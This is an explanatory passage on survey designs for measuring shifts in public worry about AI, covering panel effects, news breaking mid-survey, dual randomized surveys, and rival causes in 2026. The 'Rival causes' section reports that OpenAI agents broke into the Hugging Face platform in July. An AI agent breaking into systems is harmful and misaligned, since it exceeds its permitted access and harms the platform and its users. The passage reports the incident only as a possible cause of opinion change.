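The increase in opposition to data centres is a real change among these people. The two columns agree closely, but 94% of those in the second round had also been in the first, so the agreement doesn't show that polling different people each time is a reliable way to measure change. Wider awareness of AI doesn't explain the increase, since the share of the panel who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second.

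Panels can still lose people between rounds, and the first interview can affect answers in the second. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026) note in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* that this effect is stronger when the second interview follows soon after the first. Leaving months between interviews weakens the effect, but then more events can affect the answers.

To find out why people changed their views, researchers need to know which events happened between the interviews, and ideally to interview people just before and after each one.

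### When news interrupts a survey

When an unexpected event happens while a survey is under way, researchers can compare the people who answered before the news with those who answered after it. They have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have given the same answers, and that nothing else changed in those days.

The first assumption often fails because some people are easier to reach. Suppose retired people put the risk from AI at 20% and people with jobs at 28%. If 70% of those who answered before the news are retired but only 30% of those who answered later, the average estimate is 22.4% before the news and 25.6% after. The news appears to have raised risk estimates by 3.2 points, although nobody changed their mind. Setting a quota for retired people in each period would remove the error in this example, but Bertoli and colleagues show that quotas can make the error worse when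 one period's quota is harder to fill. The extra effort to fill it might bring in people who meet the quota but are unusual in other ways.

Randomly assigning the day each person receives an invitation works better. The remaining error comes from people who would answer on some days but not others, such as someone who ignores a survey about AI until AI is in the news. The panel study of Donald Trump's conviction, which came partway through one of its rounds, checked whether late and early respondents had differed in earlier rounds and found no sign that they had.

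Researchers sometimes try to correct for such differences by fitting a trend on each side of the event and measuring the jump between them. Bertoli and colleagues advise against relying on this, because people choose when to answer and the mix of respondents can shift abruptly, for example at the end of the working day. An event's effect can also take days to develop, so there may be no jump to measure.

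An event can change how honestly people answer surveys as well as what they believe. Bertoli and colleagues cite research which found that threatening violent events make people more inclined to give socially acceptable answers, and a frightening AI incident could have a similar effect. Insiders may also act before the public hears of an event. For example, a company might start issuing reassuring statements before it discloses a break-in. Researchers should therefore check whether survey answers changed in the days before the news broke.

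Annenberg's second round came close to a suitable design. It interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July. If the split was random, researchers could have studied an event in early July by comparing the two halves. But the margin of error for each half was about 5 percentage points, so the margin for the difference would be about 7.

### Two surveys in random order

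Some events have a known date, such as the release of a film about AI risk. For these, Bertoli and colleagues propose the dual randomized survey, which interviews everyone twice without asking anyone the same questions twice:

1. Find people who are likely to answer surveys both before and after the event.
2. Before the event, randomly give each person either survey A, which asks about AI risk, or survey B, which covers something unrelated.
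3. After the event, give each person the survey they have not yet taken.
4. Keep only the people who completed both, and compare the answers to survey A from before the event with those from after it.

The order of the surveys is random, so the two groups should be alike, and nobody has an earlier answer to repeat. The design assumes that survey B doesn't affect answers to survey A, which would be false if B included questions about nuclear war. It also assumes that the order doesn't affect who finishes. If 1,000 people complete both surveys, about 500 should have taken A first, give or take 31. A count of 560 would suggest that one of the surveys led people to drop out. Like every design in this section, this one can't separate the event's effect from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time.

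The dual survey is less precise than a panel of the same size. Bertoli and colleagues simulated an event that raised answers by 5 points on a 100-point scale, with 20% of panel members repeating their first answer. In that case, the panel's estimate is about 4 points. With 1,000 people, the dual survey is right on average but has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the panel is still the better choice. Above about 3,500 people, the dual survey is more accurate.

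These simulations probably favour the panel, because in them people's answers hardly vary except in response to the event. In the Annenberg panel, answers about AI's expected impact had a correlation of only 0.64 between rounds. With a correlation of about 0.6, the dual survey would become more accurate than the panel at roughly 2,700 people.

### Rival causes in 2026

Between the Observatory's last two surveys, AI systems became much more capable, industry figures gave prominent warnings, and in July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soares and Yudkowsky's book came out in September 2025, before the first of those surveys, so its launch can explain the later rise only if its influence spread slowly.

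A book could raise awareness by 10 points through its readers alone only if at least one adult in ten read it and started naming AI as a result. No book on AI risk is likely to have found that many new readers in eight months. Books can also reach people through interviews and reviews, but a national poll is a poor way to detect this. If 2% of the public read a book and their risk estimates rose by 10 points, the national average would rise by only 0.2 points. Detecting that reliably would take about 245,000 people per group, so a randomised study of readers is far more practical.

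The break-in may also have had less effect than its timing suggests. Most participants in Engagious's mid-August focus groups had not heard of it. Those groups were small, but if a quarter of Americans had heard of the break-in by the Observatory's latest survey, 40% of those people would have had to start naming AI because of it to produce the whole rise. General coverage of AI dangers could have reached more people.

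Capability gains are harder to study because they have no single date. In Annenberg's summer round, 29% of frequent AI users expected its impact to be negative, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month, even though frequent users are probably the first to notice its progress. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so this difference doesn't show that using AI reassures anyone. Researchers could learn more by randomly choosing who sees a demonstration of a current system.

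None of these polls separates the causes. Annenberg's panel stopped on 19 July and had no question about extinction, while Quinnipiac polled in March and September, with the whole summer in between. A panel survey that had collected risk estimates every month since 2025, with invitations sent in random order, could have shown whether worry jumped after the break-in or rose gradually. It would also have needed questions about what people had heard about, and when. Even then, people who knew about the break-in would probably have followed AI more closely beforehand, so audience selection would again affect any comparison between them and everyone else.

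The causes also overlap. After its August tests, Engagious recommended that campaigners describe AI's current problems first, then the Hugging Face break-in, then future catastrophe. A listener persuaded by that message has responded to an event and an argument together. An experiment can measure how the two combine by randomly assigning people who have not heard of the break-in to one of four groups, as in this invented example:

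| What the group reads | Average risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30 |
| The argument only | 33 |
| The break-in story only | 34 |
| Both | 41 |

The argument adds 3 points by itself and 7 when people have also read about the break-in. If results like these held outside the experiment, part of the change in public belief would come from the argument and the break-in combined, and no survey could divide that part between them.
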